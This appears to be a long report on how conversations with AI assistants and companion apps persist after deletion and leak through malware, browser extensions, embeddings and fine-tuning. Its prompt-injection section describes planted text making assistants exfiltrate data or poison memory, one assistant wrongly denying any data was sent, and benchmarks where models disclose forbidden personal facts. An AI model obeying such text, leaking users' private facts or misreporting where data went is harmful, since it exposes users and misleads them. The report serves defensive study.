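In *Ex Machina*, Comeaux, Spinosa and colleagues at Louisiana State University (2026) tested six companion apps with more than 25 million combined downloads. They ran the apps on an emulator simulating a Google Pixel 8 with Android 12. They had rooted it, removing the restrictions that normally keep the owner and other apps out of an app's private files. They chatted with the bots, copied the phone's storage and recorded the network traffic. Then they used whatever delete functions each app offered and checked again.

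Four of the six apps stored conversations on the device in plaintext, meaning without encryption. None of the four deleted them properly.

| App | Where the conversations were | What a user could delete | What the researchers found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | On the device, in plaintext | Only the whole account | Complete conversations in crash logs |
| Linky.AI | On the device, in plaintext | A whole conversation | The conversation, still in the database |
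| Persona.AI and Fantasy.AI | On the device, in plaintext | A whole conversation | The conversation, in the write-ahead log |
| Character.AI | On the company's servers | Single messages or the account | Deleted messages no longer came back from the server |
| Kindroid | On a server, with other data encrypted on the device | Only the whole account | Access tokens that no longer retrieved anything |

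Replika's result is the most troubling because closing an account is the clearest way a user can ask for deletion. The app wiped its main database, but full conversation histories remained in log files from Crashlytics, Google's crash-reporting service. Replika's code had evidently written message text to those logs. Before deletion, the database also contained a table of facts about the user, including interests and personality traits, and some of what the researchers call the bot's internal thoughts.

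When the researchers cleared a chat in Linky.AI, the app started a new one under a new number and left the old one in the database. To the user, this looks the same as a real deletion. The app's interface also had no option to delete the account.

Persona.AI and Fantasy.AI removed deleted entries from the main database but left them in the write-ahead log, as in the table of Joanna's message. Comeaux and colleagues report that the conversations were still recoverable after they cleared all app data. This is surprising, since Android's option for clearing an app's data normally removes its private files, and they do not explain how the log survived.

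These two apps also offered the same characters and shared a back end and a database design, so it is fairer to count three failed designs than four. Still, the three failed in different ways, which suggests that the problem isn't a single common bug.

Two of the apps, Replika and Kindroid, didn't let users delete the conversations from one bad night without deleting the entire account, including a companion they might have talked to for years. Someone in Joanna's position might well decide to keep everything.

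The study covered only Android and used a rooted emulator, whose data is easier to read than an ordinary phone's. A former partner who knows Joanna's passcode can scroll through her current chats, but he would need special software and skills to read a write-ahead log. Malware would have to get past the sandbox, and encryption makes a stolen phone's storage harder to copy. The leftover data matters most when the person examining the phone has forensic equipment, as many police forces do.

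### Records of use

The companion apps also produced data about when and how people used them. Replika stored usage statistics and an advertising identifier on the device and sent data to outside companies, including Facebook. Kindroid sent data to Facebook and TikTok's analytics service. Linky.AI logged which characters a user talked to, how often, and at what times of day the user was most active. Persona.AI and Fantasy.AI used an advertising system that recorded up to 41 measures of each user's behavior.

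Comeaux and colleagues do not report finding the text of conversations in this tracking data. But someone could still infer something about a person's state of mind from a log showing that they opened a companion app at 3 a.m. every day for two weeks. Deleting a chat is unlikely to affect that log, because the data have already gone to other companies. Character.AI's traffic also included location data with the conversations, including the city, postal code and coordinates.

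### Tokens as a way into the cloud record

Character.AI kept no messages on the phone, so a copy of the phone's storage contained no conversations, but it did contain an access token. Using the token and some details about the app and device, the researchers sent the company's server the same kind of request that the app sends, without needing the user's password. The server returned a list of the user's conversations and the messages in each one.

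The researchers got into Kindroid's records in a similar way. The app kept its main conversation logs in Firebase, a Google service that many developers use for storage and logins. The phone held a refresh token, which an app exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. The researchers could use this token to download the full conversation history.

Kindroid was the only one of the six apps that encrypted sensitive data on the device, namely the character's backstory and what the assistant had stored about the user. It used AES-256, a strong standard cipher, but derived the key from the user's ID, which was also in the phone's files. Anyone who could copy the encrypted files could also copy the ID and work out the key. A random key held in the phone's secure enclave would have made the copied files useless by themselves.

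One advantage of cloud storage is that a company can cancel the token used to retrieve conversations. After the researchers deleted their Kindroid account, the token and IDs stayed on the phone but no longer retrieved any conversations. A thief who has already copied a plaintext database can still read it, whatever the company does.

Comeaux and colleagues conclude that the apps with server storage deleted the data or made it inaccessible. But their method was less likely to find leftovers on the servers, where they could only check what was returned to their requests, than on the emulator, where they could search every file. If Character.AI had kept deleted messages in a backup or crash log on its servers, as Replika did on the phone, this test would not have detected them.

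### Programs that run models on a computer

Someone who runs a model on their own laptop avoids the company's servers, but deletion depends entirely on the program and the computer. Jeong, Lee and Park (2025), in *LangurTrace*, tested deletion on Windows 11. They had 100 chats in each of five programs and deleted 50 of them through the program's interface. In the programs that accepted files, they also uploaded 100 files and deleted 50. They then tried to recover the deleted items with LangurTrace, a free tool they wrote for this purpose.

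| Program | Deleted chats recovered | Deleted uploads recovered | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan | 50 of 50 | Not tested | A detailed log also recorded the chats |
| Chatbox | 29 of 50 | 50 of 50 | The program made periodic backups and kept the uploaded files |
| Msty | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | The program left uploads in a separate folder |
| LM Studio | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | The tool found no remaining copy |
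| GPT4All | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | The program keeps uploads inside the chat file |

Jan deleted chats from the place where it normally stored them, but it also kept a plaintext log of nearly everything it did, including what the user typed. Anyone who opened that log could still read the user's messages after the chats were deleted. The log also contained the keys that connect Jan to paid cloud services.

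Chatbox keeps all its conversations and settings in a single file. It periodically backs up that file and discards older backups, so whether a deleted chat survives depends partly on timing. A user who deleted two chats a few hours apart could permanently erase one and leave the other in a backup, and nothing on the screen would show which was which.

Msty's result is easy to misjudge because LangurTrace found no trace of the deleted conversation, but attached files remained. For a user who had attached a hospital letter or a scanned diary, those files could be worse to leave behind than the chat.

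The zeros in the table mean that the tool found nothing, which does not prove that nothing was left. Jeong and colleagues did not search write-ahead logs, free space in databases, the computer's working memory or the drive snapshots that Windows can keep. Msty stores its chats in an SQLite database, so deleted messages may well remain in places the researchers did not search.

Murtuza describes another reason for caution about LM Studio, which is a separate store of every request the program processes, including requests from other software. Jeong and colleagues do not mention this store. Murtuza also lists uploaded files among the items that may remain after a chat is deleted, whereas Jeong and colleagues recovered none of their 50 uploaded files. Murtuza tested a later version of the program, which may explain the difference.

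Some traces survived even in LM Studio. Jeong and colleagues recovered its record of all five models they had downloaded and deleted. Such a record contains no conversations, but some models are built for particular purposes, and a model's name can reveal what someone wanted it for. A relative who found that Joanna had downloaded a counseling model could guess why, even without reading her conversations.

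Programs with fewer features tend to leave less on the disk. Murtuza ran a script of ten prompts in three programs on Windows and Linux, this time without deleting anything, and then searched the disk for the text. LM Studio had saved every prompt and answer, with times. Ollama, which people can use by typing commands, had saved the prompts but not the answers. With llama.cpp, a more basic program that also runs on typed commands, the computer's command history kept any prompt typed as part of the command that started the program, but nothing from an interactive session was on the disk.

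Few people would choose a mental health tool because it doesn't save their conversations. A history they can scroll through and search is useful, particularly to someone trying to see whether this month is better than the last, and a program cannot offer one without saving the text.

Recovering such traces also takes less expertise than it used to. Jeong and colleagues and Comeaux and colleagues have each published software that automates much of the work. *Conversational AI forensics* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general procedure for investigating ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude.

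### ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini

General assistants vary as much as the companion apps do. In a 2025 study of three phone apps, summarized in International Forensic Scientist Awards' *Forensic and Privacy Analysis of LLM Mobile Apps*, Tyagi, Gong and Karabiyik found that the ChatGPT app stored conversation histories in plaintext on both Android and iPhone, as OpenAI's Mac app did until 2024. Microsoft's Copilot also kept conversations in plaintext. Google's Gemini kept them in the cloud, from which the account holder can download them with Google Takeout, the company's export service.

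The ChatGPT app was found to have a readable copy of the chat history on the phone as well as the record in the user's account, so a user who thinks of the history as being on OpenAI's servers also has it on their device.

Gemini also left traces on the phone, although not the conversation itself. Kim, Yoo and colleagues used the app on a Samsung phone for *Forensic Analysis of Data Leakage Indicators in Mobile Gemini User Content Interactions*, presented in December 2025. Android's system log recorded the name and location of a PDF they sent to Gemini. A file name such as "discharge summary psychiatric ward" would be revealing on its own. The account's Takeout export contained the user's questions, Gemini's answers and the exact times. Someone who gets into the Google account can therefore obtain the whole history in an organized form, without forensic tools.

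In *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (2025), Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues used the app to produce text, then removed the app and compared what they could find on the computer before and after. Part of an email ChatGPT had written remained in the computer's working memory after the removal. Entries in the Windows registry, a database of settings, survived the removal and a shutdown.

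The registry entries that Kankanamge and colleagues describe contain settings and file locations. These show that ChatGPT was once installed but reveal little about what anyone said to it, although the paper presents them as supporting evidence of chat data. The researchers also did not test an encrypted drive, which could have kept an investigator from reading the disk of a switched-off computer.

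Uninstalling an app does not necessarily delete the conversations. If Joanna uninstalls ChatGPT because she regrets what she wrote, the chats remain in her account and will appear on any device where she signs in.

### Text in working memory

Working memory holds whatever a program is currently using. An assistant needs the conversation there to display it, and a model running on the device also needs it there to write the next reply. When programs finish with this space, they generally mark it as free without wiping it.

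Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues, in *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, studied ten Android apps that run models on the phone. Deleting a conversation cleared it from the phone's storage, a better result than for most of the companion apps, but the text stayed in the running app's memory until a new conversation overwrote it.

This is a narrow risk for most people. An investigator has to capture the memory while the app is still running, because the contents disappear when it shuts down. Restarting the phone after deleting a sensitive chat would probably be enough to clear it from memory. Computers need a little more care because they sometimes move part of their working memory to the drive when it runs low, and a fragment of a chat could remain there after a restart.

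### What separates apps that delete well from those that don't

Storing conversations on a device does not in itself make deletion more or less thorough. GPT4All and Linky.AI both stored conversations locally, but LangurTrace found nothing left of the chats deleted from GPT4All, while Linky.AI had not removed deleted chats at all.

The number of places where an app writes the same words seems to matter more. GPT4All puts attachments inside the chat file, so deleting that file deletes them too. Every additional place needs its own deletion code, which the developer has to remember to write. Msty's developers wrote code to delete the conversation but missed the attachments.

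Logs need particular scrutiny because developers tend to think of them as technical records. Software can log that a message failed to send at 1:42 a.m. without including the message. Replika's crash logs and Jan's detailed log both contained the text of messages, and in both cases that text remained after the deletion. Leaving it out would make some faults harder to diagnose, but that is a reasonable trade-off for software that people use to discuss suicide.

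Chatbox's periodic backups protect users from losing every chat to one damaged file, but the app gave users no dependable way to recover a deleted chat or to erase one completely. People in distress may delete things they later want back, such as a conversation that helped. An app could support both recovery and permanent deletion by keeping deleted chats in a visible trash folder for a stated period, then removing the backups along with the original.

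An app can keep deleted chats from being recovered from its database by overwriting the entries and emptying the write-ahead log, or by encrypting each chat with its own key and destroying the key. These methods are well known, but they don't help if the delete button only starts a new conversation, as Linky.AI's did.

Developers could catch many of these failures with a simple test. Murtuza put made-up keywords into the test conversations so they would be easy to find later. Before each release, a developer could likewise send a message containing a nonsense word, delete it, and search everything the app has written to the device. That would very likely have exposed the leftovers in Replika, Linky.AI and Jan. Joanna could try it on her laptop with a program that stores chats locally, but a plain search would miss Chatbox's attachments, which the program encodes, and any backup copy on another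 drive.

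## Leaks through malware, browser extensions and the assistant's own connections

Someone can get Joanna's chats without touching her laptop. A program already running on it or an extension in her browser can copy them. The assistant can also send them out, either because an outsider has planted an instruction or because it includes too much from them in an ordinary email.

### Why one program can read another's files

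Desktop operating systems mostly control access to files by user account. When Joanna opens a program on her laptop, it runs under her account and can open nearly any file she could open herself. A photo editor needs this access to find pictures wherever she saved them. But a game from a dubious website gets the same access, so it can read a folder of saved chats without a password or any fault in the assistant.

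On a phone, the sandbox would normally limit the same game to its own files. According to 9to5Mac, all third-party iPhone apps run in a sandbox, but Apple left sandboxing optional when it added it to the Mac in 2011, because some complex programs need access to the whole disk.

The developer Pedro José Pereira Vieito, quoted by Bitdefender, explained that since 2018 macOS has asked users before a program opens their contacts, mail, photos or the data of a sandboxed app. An app that opts out of the sandbox loses this protection for its own files.

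Spyware can get around a phone's sandbox by exploiting a flaw in the operating system, and an Android app can read text on the screen if the user grants it accessibility access. An attacker on a phone needs such a flaw or permission, but ordinary malware on a desktop often needs neither.

### The ChatGPT app for Mac

In mid-2024, Pereira Vieito wondered why OpenAI had opted out of the sandbox for its new Mac app, so he looked at where the app kept its data. He found the user's conversations in plaintext in an ordinary folder. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Mac App Stored User Chats in Plain Text* (2024) explains that Apple's sandbox requirement for Mac App Store apps did not apply because OpenAI offered the app only on its own website.

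Pereira Vieito wrote a small program that displayed the chats in its own window. Jay Peters, a reporter at The Verge, tried it successfully and found that he could also read his conversations just by changing a file's name. 9to5Mac built another tool that collected the chats with one click and no request for permission. Critics found the same weakness in the first version of Windows Recall, Microsoft's feature that saves pictures of the screen.

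The folder could also hold chats typed on other devices. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Mac App Stored Conversation History Outside the Sandbox* describes a first-hand case in which the app had downloaded the user's entire ChatGPT history after sign-in, before the user had held a conversation in it. Someone like Joanna, who mostly types on her phone, could therefore have lost the benefit of the phone's sandbox by signing in once on a laptop.

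After The Verge contacted OpenAI, the company released version 1.2024.171, which encrypts the saved conversations. Pereira Vieito's program stopped working, and Peters could no longer read his chats in the folder. OpenAI's statement mentioned encryption but not the sandbox, which Pixel Envy considered the more serious omission. Many Mac apps store sensitive data in plaintext, but a sandbox makes that data harder for other programs to reach. Without a sandbox, encryption protects the data only to the extent that the key is protected.

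Tenable's *CVE-2024-40594* (2024), the public record of the flaw, rates its severity as low, at 2.3 out of 10. The rating assumes that an attacker needs high privileges on the computer and that the loss of confidentiality is limited. Both assumptions are doubtful, since 9to5Mac's tool needed no special permission and the folder could hold everything a person had ever told ChatGPT. But the testers read only their own chats and reported no criminal use of the flaw.

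### How infostealers reached assistants' files

Infostealers often arrive with pirated software or a fake installer. They have traditionally copied browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets into an archive that criminals call a log. The operator can use the log or sell it.

In January 2026, the security company Hudson Rock warned that OpenClaw, then named ClawdBot, would be an attractive addition to such lists. Hudson Rock's *ClawdBot* (2026) says the agent keeps its memory and access tokens in plaintext files, which programs running as the user can often read. It warns that MEMORY.md could reveal what users are working on, whom they trust and their "private anxieties". The sample files in the warning were reconstructions, so the threat was still a prediction at that point.

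The first known theft came less than three weeks later, on February 13, according to Paubox. Hudson Rock reported that the malware took the victim's OpenClaw settings, which contained an email address and an access token, and a private key that identified the device. It also took MEMORY.md and two other files that guide the agent's behavior. Hudson Rock's technology chief told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, which criminals have used since 2018.

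Vidar collected files with certain extensions and folders with certain names, and the OpenClaw agent's folder matched, although the malware had no special component for OpenClaw. Criminals can therefore steal people's chats without taking any particular interest in them. The case involved a single victim, though, and Hudson Rock only inferred that the memory files "likely" contained sensitive daily logs. Its report does not show that the files mentioned anyone's health.

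By September 2026, some infostealers included specific AI tools among their targets. BlackFog, which sells software to prevent data theft, examined one called Bee Stealer. Its seller claimed that it collected logins and chat histories from Claude and from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. BlackFog found the tools' folder names in the malware's code but could not confirm all of the seller's claims.

The same month, the security company Gen Digital published a wider survey, Rubín's *Infostealers Have Found a New Target*. Rubín describes collection rules from several malware families and writes that almost every day another stealer adds AI agents to its rules.

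| Infostealer | AI tools on its list | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Amatera | Cline, Continue | Rubín |
| Remus | Claude, Cursor, OpenCode | Rubín |
| CallbackBeaver | Claude, Cursor | Rubín |
| Djinn Stealer (Mac) | Claude, Codex, Gemini, Cline, OpenCode, Kilo | Rubín |
| Bee Stealer | Claude, Codex | BlackFog |

Over three months, Gen's Windows software detected the infostealers Amatera or Remus on the computers of tens of thousands of customers. In the first half of 2026, it detected infostealers of any kind on the computers of more than 3.3 million customers.

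Gen sells security software, so it benefits when people worry about malware. It counted detections rather than thefts, and its software may have stopped many of those infections. Rubín studied mainly tools that programmers use to write code, and the table includes no companion or mental-health apps. There is therefore little evidence that criminals are looking for conversations about mental health. According to the reports, criminals are interested in AI tools because the tools' files contain tokens, source code and company secrets.

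The list could change quickly because many infostealers receive their collection rules over the internet, so an operator can add a folder without rebuilding the malware or infecting anyone again. The operator only needs to know where a popular app keeps its chats, and the forensic studies have already published those locations for several apps. A copied folder may also include deleted messages that remain in the app's journals and logs.

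Criminals would still have to find the chats among thousands of stolen files, but this is getting easier. Bee Stealer's control panel lets operators search stolen data for any phrase. It also uses a language model to write a short profile of each victim from the log, including who the person seems to be and which services they use. BlackFog found no evidence that this model reads the documents the malware collects, but it would probably not be hard to add this ability. The model could then pick out the chats most suitable for blackmail.

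Encryption at rest may not help much, as Rubín also warns, because the infostealer runs as the user. After an infection, Joanna would have to sign out of all her assistant's sessions from a clean device, because a new password and a second login step may not stop someone with a stolen token that still works.

### Browser extensions that copy chats

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to the browser, such as ad blocking. Many extensions have permission to read every page the user visits, including an AI assistant's. These extensions can read the conversation as it appears on the page, after any decryption, so it makes little difference whether the saved copy is on the device or in an encrypted cloud account.

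G DATA's *Browser Spy-Ons* (2026) cites an estimate that Google Chrome extensions advertised as helping with AI had 115 million users by March 2026.

Two Chrome extensions with about 900,000 users between them were copying people's conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek, according to OX Security's *900K Users Compromised*. Their makers had cloned a legitimate product that adds a chat panel to the browser, so the extensions worked as advertised. They asked for permission to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data". If the user agreed, they copied the questions and answers, along with the address of every open page, and sent everything to the operators' server every 30 minutes. One of them carried a Featured badge, which Google gives to extensions that follow its recommended practices.

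Microsoft found that later updates switched the extensions' data collection back on for users who had turned it off. It also saw AI-controlled browsers install the extensions without their users' explicit approval. Its security software detected related activity in more than 20,000 organizations, so someone who used an assistant for private matters on a work computer could have been affected.

OX Security says the extensions took complete conversations, while Microsoft describes segments and excerpts. The figure of 900,000 counts installations, and some of those people may never have opened ChatGPT or DeepSeek with the extension running. OX Security reported the extensions to Google on December 29, 2025, and they were gone from the store by late January, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026). Their removal did not delete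 the chats already on the operators' server.

In a larger case, Koi, which sells tools for detecting risky software, examined Urban VPN Proxy and related extensions from the same publisher, with more than 8 million users in total. An update in July 2025 added code to Urban VPN Proxy that captured conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants. Browsers install such updates automatically. The code ran even when the VPN was off, and users could stop it only by removing the extension. The publisher did disclose the collection, at least in its privacy policy.

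According to the privacy policy, the publisher collected AI prompts and answers, disclosed prompts for "marketing analytics purposes", and shared browsing data with an affiliated company, BiScience, which Koi describes as a data broker. Yet the extension's installation page stated that the developer did not sell users' data to third parties, outside approved uses. People who had installed the extension before the update never saw the new consent notice, and installing a VPN for privacy does not amount to meaningful consent to these practices.

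The closest evidence that mental-health conversations reach buyers comes from the AI specialist Lee S. Dryburgh. Free add-ons such as ad blockers and VPNs can feed people's chats into a searchable database that customers pay to use, according to SC Media's *Expert flags misuse of AI chatbot messages*, which summarizes a report in The Register. Dryburgh ran 205 searches on one commercial platform and found about 490 prompts from at least 435 users, including discussions of mental health, medical diagnoses and immigration status. The database replaced users' identities with codes but kept the full text, which sometimes included names and birth dates. Because Dryburgh searched for sensitive topics, the results cannot be used to estimate how much of the database covers them.

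### How planted text can make an assistant leak

A language model receives the user's request, its saved notes and any web page or email it is reading, all as text. It cannot always reliably distinguish the user's instructions from material it is only meant to work on. Prompt injection exploits this. The danger is greatest when an assistant can read private records, read text written by strangers and send data out. Stealing data through an assistant is much harder if it lacks any one of these abilities.

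A model running on the user's own computer can still leak data. In *Silent Egress* (2026), a small local model read web pages containing hidden instructions to send data to an outside server, and it obeyed in nearly nine out of ten of 480 runs. It never contacted that server in 120 further runs with harmless pages, so the planted text was the cause. An agent like this could read Joanna's chats from her disk and send them to an outside server without any AI company being involved.

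Two demonstrations show what such an attack could do in ChatGPT. In the first, Radware's *ZombieAgent*, researchers used the features that let ChatGPT remember facts and connect to services such as Gmail. They gave it a file containing hidden instructions, which ChatGPT saved to its memory. From then on, it leaked information whenever the user sent a message, even in a new chat. A user would have had to share the file only once. The researchers also altered the medical history in ChatGPT's memory, which led it to give harmful advice.

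OpenAI had already tried to prevent this by restricting how ChatGPT could combine memory and connected accounts in one chat, but the restriction did not cover every order in which ChatGPT might use them. Radware reported the flaw on September 26, 2025, and three days later sent an improved version of the attack that worked every time. OpenAI fixed the flaw on December 16.

The second demonstration, described in Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), is closer to how people talk about their health. Researchers built a custom version of ChatGPT that acted as a personal doctor. A test user uploaded lab results that included the patient's name and described some symptoms. ChatGPT gave an ordinary-looking assessment, while the researchers' server received both the assessment and the patient's identity. When the user asked whether the data had been sent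 anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not.

The model's reply was wrong because it was based on OpenAI's intended design, in which that part of the system had no outside connection. An assistant's own account of where data went is therefore poor evidence. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem, and it completed the fix on February 20, 2026.

Fixing one leak route does not fix the model's tendency to follow planted text. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) compared an older phrasing of such text with a new one. The older phrasing worked in 4 of 136 attempts (about 3%) and the new one in 121 of 168 (about 72%). The researchers also got ChatGPT to leak a fictitious person's birthday. A product that resists older attacks may still fail against reworded ones.

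In the broadest test of attacks through memory, *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (October 2026), Leong tested 29 hosted models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in a simulated office. In the first session, the assistant read a document that looked like a company compliance rule but contained an instruction to copy outgoing emails to an attacker's address. After two unrelated sessions, the user asked in a fourth for a draft of a project update, and Leong checked whether the assistant sent a copy to the attacker.

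Seven models did so in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more did so less often. No Anthropic model did it more than once in ten. Three models had perfect scores over 40 runs each, but they had sent hardly any email, so they had little opportunity to leak anything. When Leong supplied the content and asked them to send it, GPT-5.4 leaked in all 20 runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 and GPT-5.6-sol in 5.

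Leong also tried six defenses on nine models that anyone can download. Five of the defenses achieved nothing on the seven models with reproducible results. Filters on the user's messages missed the planted text because it came in through a document, and adding security rules to the model's instructions did not help either. Removing the tool for reading saved memories stopped every leak on those seven models, but it also removes most of the memory's usefulness. In a separate test, some models got around this defense by finding the original document again.

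The tools and emails were simulated, and the assistant was certain to come across the planted document, so these rates do not describe everyday use. They do show that saving a bad instruction and acting on it are different failures, which developers need to test separately.

Newer models are better at resisting some attacks. In *Bad Memory* (2026), instructions planted in an agent's memory files never got Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 to give away login credentials in ten attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did so in eight. But similar instructions got Opus 4.7 to use a tool without authorization in nine attempts and GPT-5.5 in eight. Developers may have trained these models to treat password theft as serious, but it is far from certain that the models are as careful with a note about someone's depression.

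### Assistants that share too much without an attacker

An assistant with a memory can also reveal private facts while carrying out an ordinary request. If Joanna asks it to draft an email telling Colin that she will be late, it might explain the delay by saying that she has been struggling since she stopped her medication. She may notice this before she sends the email, but if she has let the assistant send emails on its own, the message may go out before she sees it.

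*HEAMS* (2026) measured this kind of leak with 729 tasks. In each task, the assistant needed some stored facts but was not allowed to disclose others. The table shows how often assistants disclosed the forbidden facts, and how often they were helpful without disclosing any.

| What the assistant could remember | Forbidden facts disclosed | Tasks done helpfully with no leak |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2% | 33.2% |
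| All the facts, placed directly in the model's input | 50.8% | 29.1% |
| Facts found by one of four memory systems | 35.3% to 53.3% | 22.8% to 30.9% |
| Facts found by one of those systems, but only when the task needed them | 16.7% | 46.0% |

Without memory, the assistant leaked little but was helpful in only about a third of the tasks. Memory made it much more helpful, but it then disclosed about half of the information it should have withheld. Restricting it to the facts needed for the task worked best, but it still disclosed one in six of the facts it should have withheld.

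Another test, CIMemories, uses ten invented people with an average of 147 personal facts each, in areas including mental health, finance and relationships (*Loose Lips*, 2026). The assistant has to complete tasks such as writing to an employer or negotiating with a landlord. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that leading models disclosed inappropriate facts at rates of up to 69%. Another AI model decided which facts were inappropriate. Few people would want a landlord to hear about a suicide attempt, but they might disagree with some of the model's choices.

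*Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that a model tuned to be more helpful may start adding stored details where they don't belong, such as a family inheritance dispute in a visa application. A developer who checks only whether answers are more useful could easily miss this, or even count it as an improvement.

### Turning embeddings back into text

Some assistants build a search index that stores each passage as an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents its meaning. The numbers look meaningless to a person, and some developers have treated them as a safe substitute for the text.

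To see why it isn't, call the text x, the embedding model φ (phi) and the resulting list of numbers e, so that e = φ(x). An attacker who has e but not x can look for a text whose embedding is as close to e as possible:

recovered text = the text y for which cos(φ(y), e) is highest

Here cos is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 when the directions are identical and close to 0 when the lists are unrelated. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the stolen one was (0.6, 0.8). A guess with the embedding (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, while a guess with the embedding (1, 0) has only 0.6, so the attacker would try to improve the first guess. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, which leaves far fewer sentences that fit.

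There are too many possible sentences to try them all, so the leading method, published in 2023, trains one model to guess the text and a second to correct the guess over several rounds. In its best setting, it recovered 92% of short texts exactly.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied the method to newer commercial systems in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* They used 800 prompts about health, each 60 to 80 characters long, or roughly one short sentence. Ignoring capital letters, they recovered 47.4% of the prompts exactly from embeddings made by OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, 31.6% from Mistral's embeddings, and 14.8% from those of an older free system. For general prompts of the same length, they recovered 24.5% with OpenAI's system.

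Health prompts may have been easier to recover because many follow the same pattern, such as "What are the symptoms of". The researchers did not test how many prompts their software could have guessed without the embeddings, so some of its success may not have come from them. The prompts were also not medical records or diary entries, and the results may not hold for the longer passages in a typical memory index. But an inexact recovery can still do harm, because an employer would learn a great deal from a version that has the right antidepressant and the wrong date.

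A thief can simply read the notes if they are stored on the same laptop as the index. Inversion matters when someone gets only the embeddings, for example from a company that stores them without the text, or from an index that survives after the user deletes the notes. The attacker must also know which model produced the embeddings and be able to use it, which is easy with a commercial model.

Developers can weaken the standard attack by adding random noise to embeddings. But *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) presents an attack designed for noisy embeddings, so noise may not protect against every attack. Too much noise would also make the index worse at finding the right note.

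### Models that repeat their training text

OpenClaw personalizes its answers by giving the model saved notes, without changing the model itself. A developer could instead fine-tune the model by training it further on the user's conversations. The model's parameters may then store some of the text, and a suitable prompt can make the model output it.

Fine-tuning on a personal computer usually uses a method called LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a much smaller add-on. This seems to reduce the risk. In tests on GPT-2 and Llama 3 models, *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that LoRA led to far less memorization than training the whole model, and almost no copying of passages. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger add-ons memorize more, but only up to a certain size.

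A model that memorizes less can still reveal personal details from its training text. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested a Llama model with one billion parameters, small enough for a phone. With a small add-on, the model's most likely answers contained 17 different personal details from that text. When the researchers also sampled less likely answers, they found 165. An add-on eight times as large raised these numbers only slightly, to 23 and 199.

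The findings are compatible if the studies measured different things. A model can avoid copying whole passages and still repeat a name or a phone number, and a name next to a diagnosis is enough to expose someone's mental-health information. How much a model would reveal depends on the text, the training and how often a detail occurs. A year of one person's chats is likely to repeat the same few facts many times.

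A fine-tuned model also complicates deletion. If Joanna's assistant had been fine-tuned on her chats, erasing them would not change the model, and anyone who copied the model file could still question it. She would also have to delete the fine-tuned add-on and train a new one without the conversations she wanted erased.

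## Theft, seizure and people with access to the device

Someone who has Joanna's unlocked phone or laptop can open the assistant and read her chats without malware. If the device is locked, their access depends mostly on whether they know her passcode and whether she has unlocked the device since it last started.

### How a passcode protects stored chats

Current phones encrypt all their storage, so an intruder has to get the key. An iPhone uses a chain of them. The phone creates a new 256-bit key for every file, as Apple explains in its security documentation. A class key, shared by all files with the same level of protection, unlocks the file keys. According to Apple's *Data Protection classes*, the phone protects most class keys with a further key that it calculates from the passcode and the UID, a secret number built into the chip:

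passcode + UID → class key → file key → readable chat

Software cannot read the UID out of the chip, so a thief has to guess passcodes on the phone itself rather than copying the storage to a faster computer and trying them there.

Android has a similar design. The Android Open Source Project, which publishes the system's code, describes a long random secret that protects the key to each user's data. The phone needs both the user's PIN and its own security hardware to unlock that secret. When the user changes the PIN, the phone deletes the link between the secret and the old PIN.

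Laptops vary more in how they protect the encryption key. Macs with Apple's own chips use one key for the whole volume, but Apple says this key depends on the user's password only if the user turns on FileVault. On many Windows laptops, a security chip releases the key at startup, before anyone types a password. This protects the files if someone removes the drive, but a thief who has the whole laptop only needs to get past the login screen.

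### Why it matters whether the device has been unlocked

A phone that has just started and is waiting for its passcode does not yet have the key to most of its user's files. After the first unlock, it normally keeps that key in memory even when the screen is locked, so that apps can still download messages or sync chats.

On an iPhone, an app's developer decides how strictly to protect each file. The default for third-party apps keeps the decryption key in memory until the phone restarts. A stricter class, Complete Protection, discards the key about ten seconds after the screen locks, if the phone is set to require a passcode immediately.

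| State of the iPhone | Chats with the default protection | Chats with Complete Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Started, but not yet unlocked | Key unavailable | Key unavailable |
| Unlocked earlier, now locked | Key in memory | Key discarded |
| Unlocked | Readable | Readable |

When the decryption key is in memory, a thief still can't open the app from the lock screen, but anyone with a tool that bypasses the lock screen can read the files without the passcode.

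Complete Protection would suit an app that people use to discuss suicide, but the app could not read or add to its old chats while the phone was locked. Apple has an intermediate class for this problem, which uses one key that can only lock a file and another that opens it. A locked phone can save a new file with the first key, as it does when it downloads an email attachment, but needs the passcode, a face or a fingerprint to open that file again. An assistant could use the same method to save a reply that arrives after the phone locks.

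By default, Android keeps app data in storage that stays locked after a restart until the user first unlocks the phone. Until then, the phone can ring and sound an alarm, but it can't open chats kept in that storage.

On a Mac, the encryption key stays available while the user is logged in, even if the screen is locked. If Joanna closes her laptop at night without logging out or shutting it down, the key is still available. She would have to shut it down to get the full benefit of the encryption.

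### How long it takes to guess a passcode

Apple deliberately makes each guess slow. Apple's *Passcodes and passwords* puts the time at about 80 milliseconds, or 0.08 seconds, so the time needed to try every passcode is:

longest time = number of possible passcodes × 0.08 seconds

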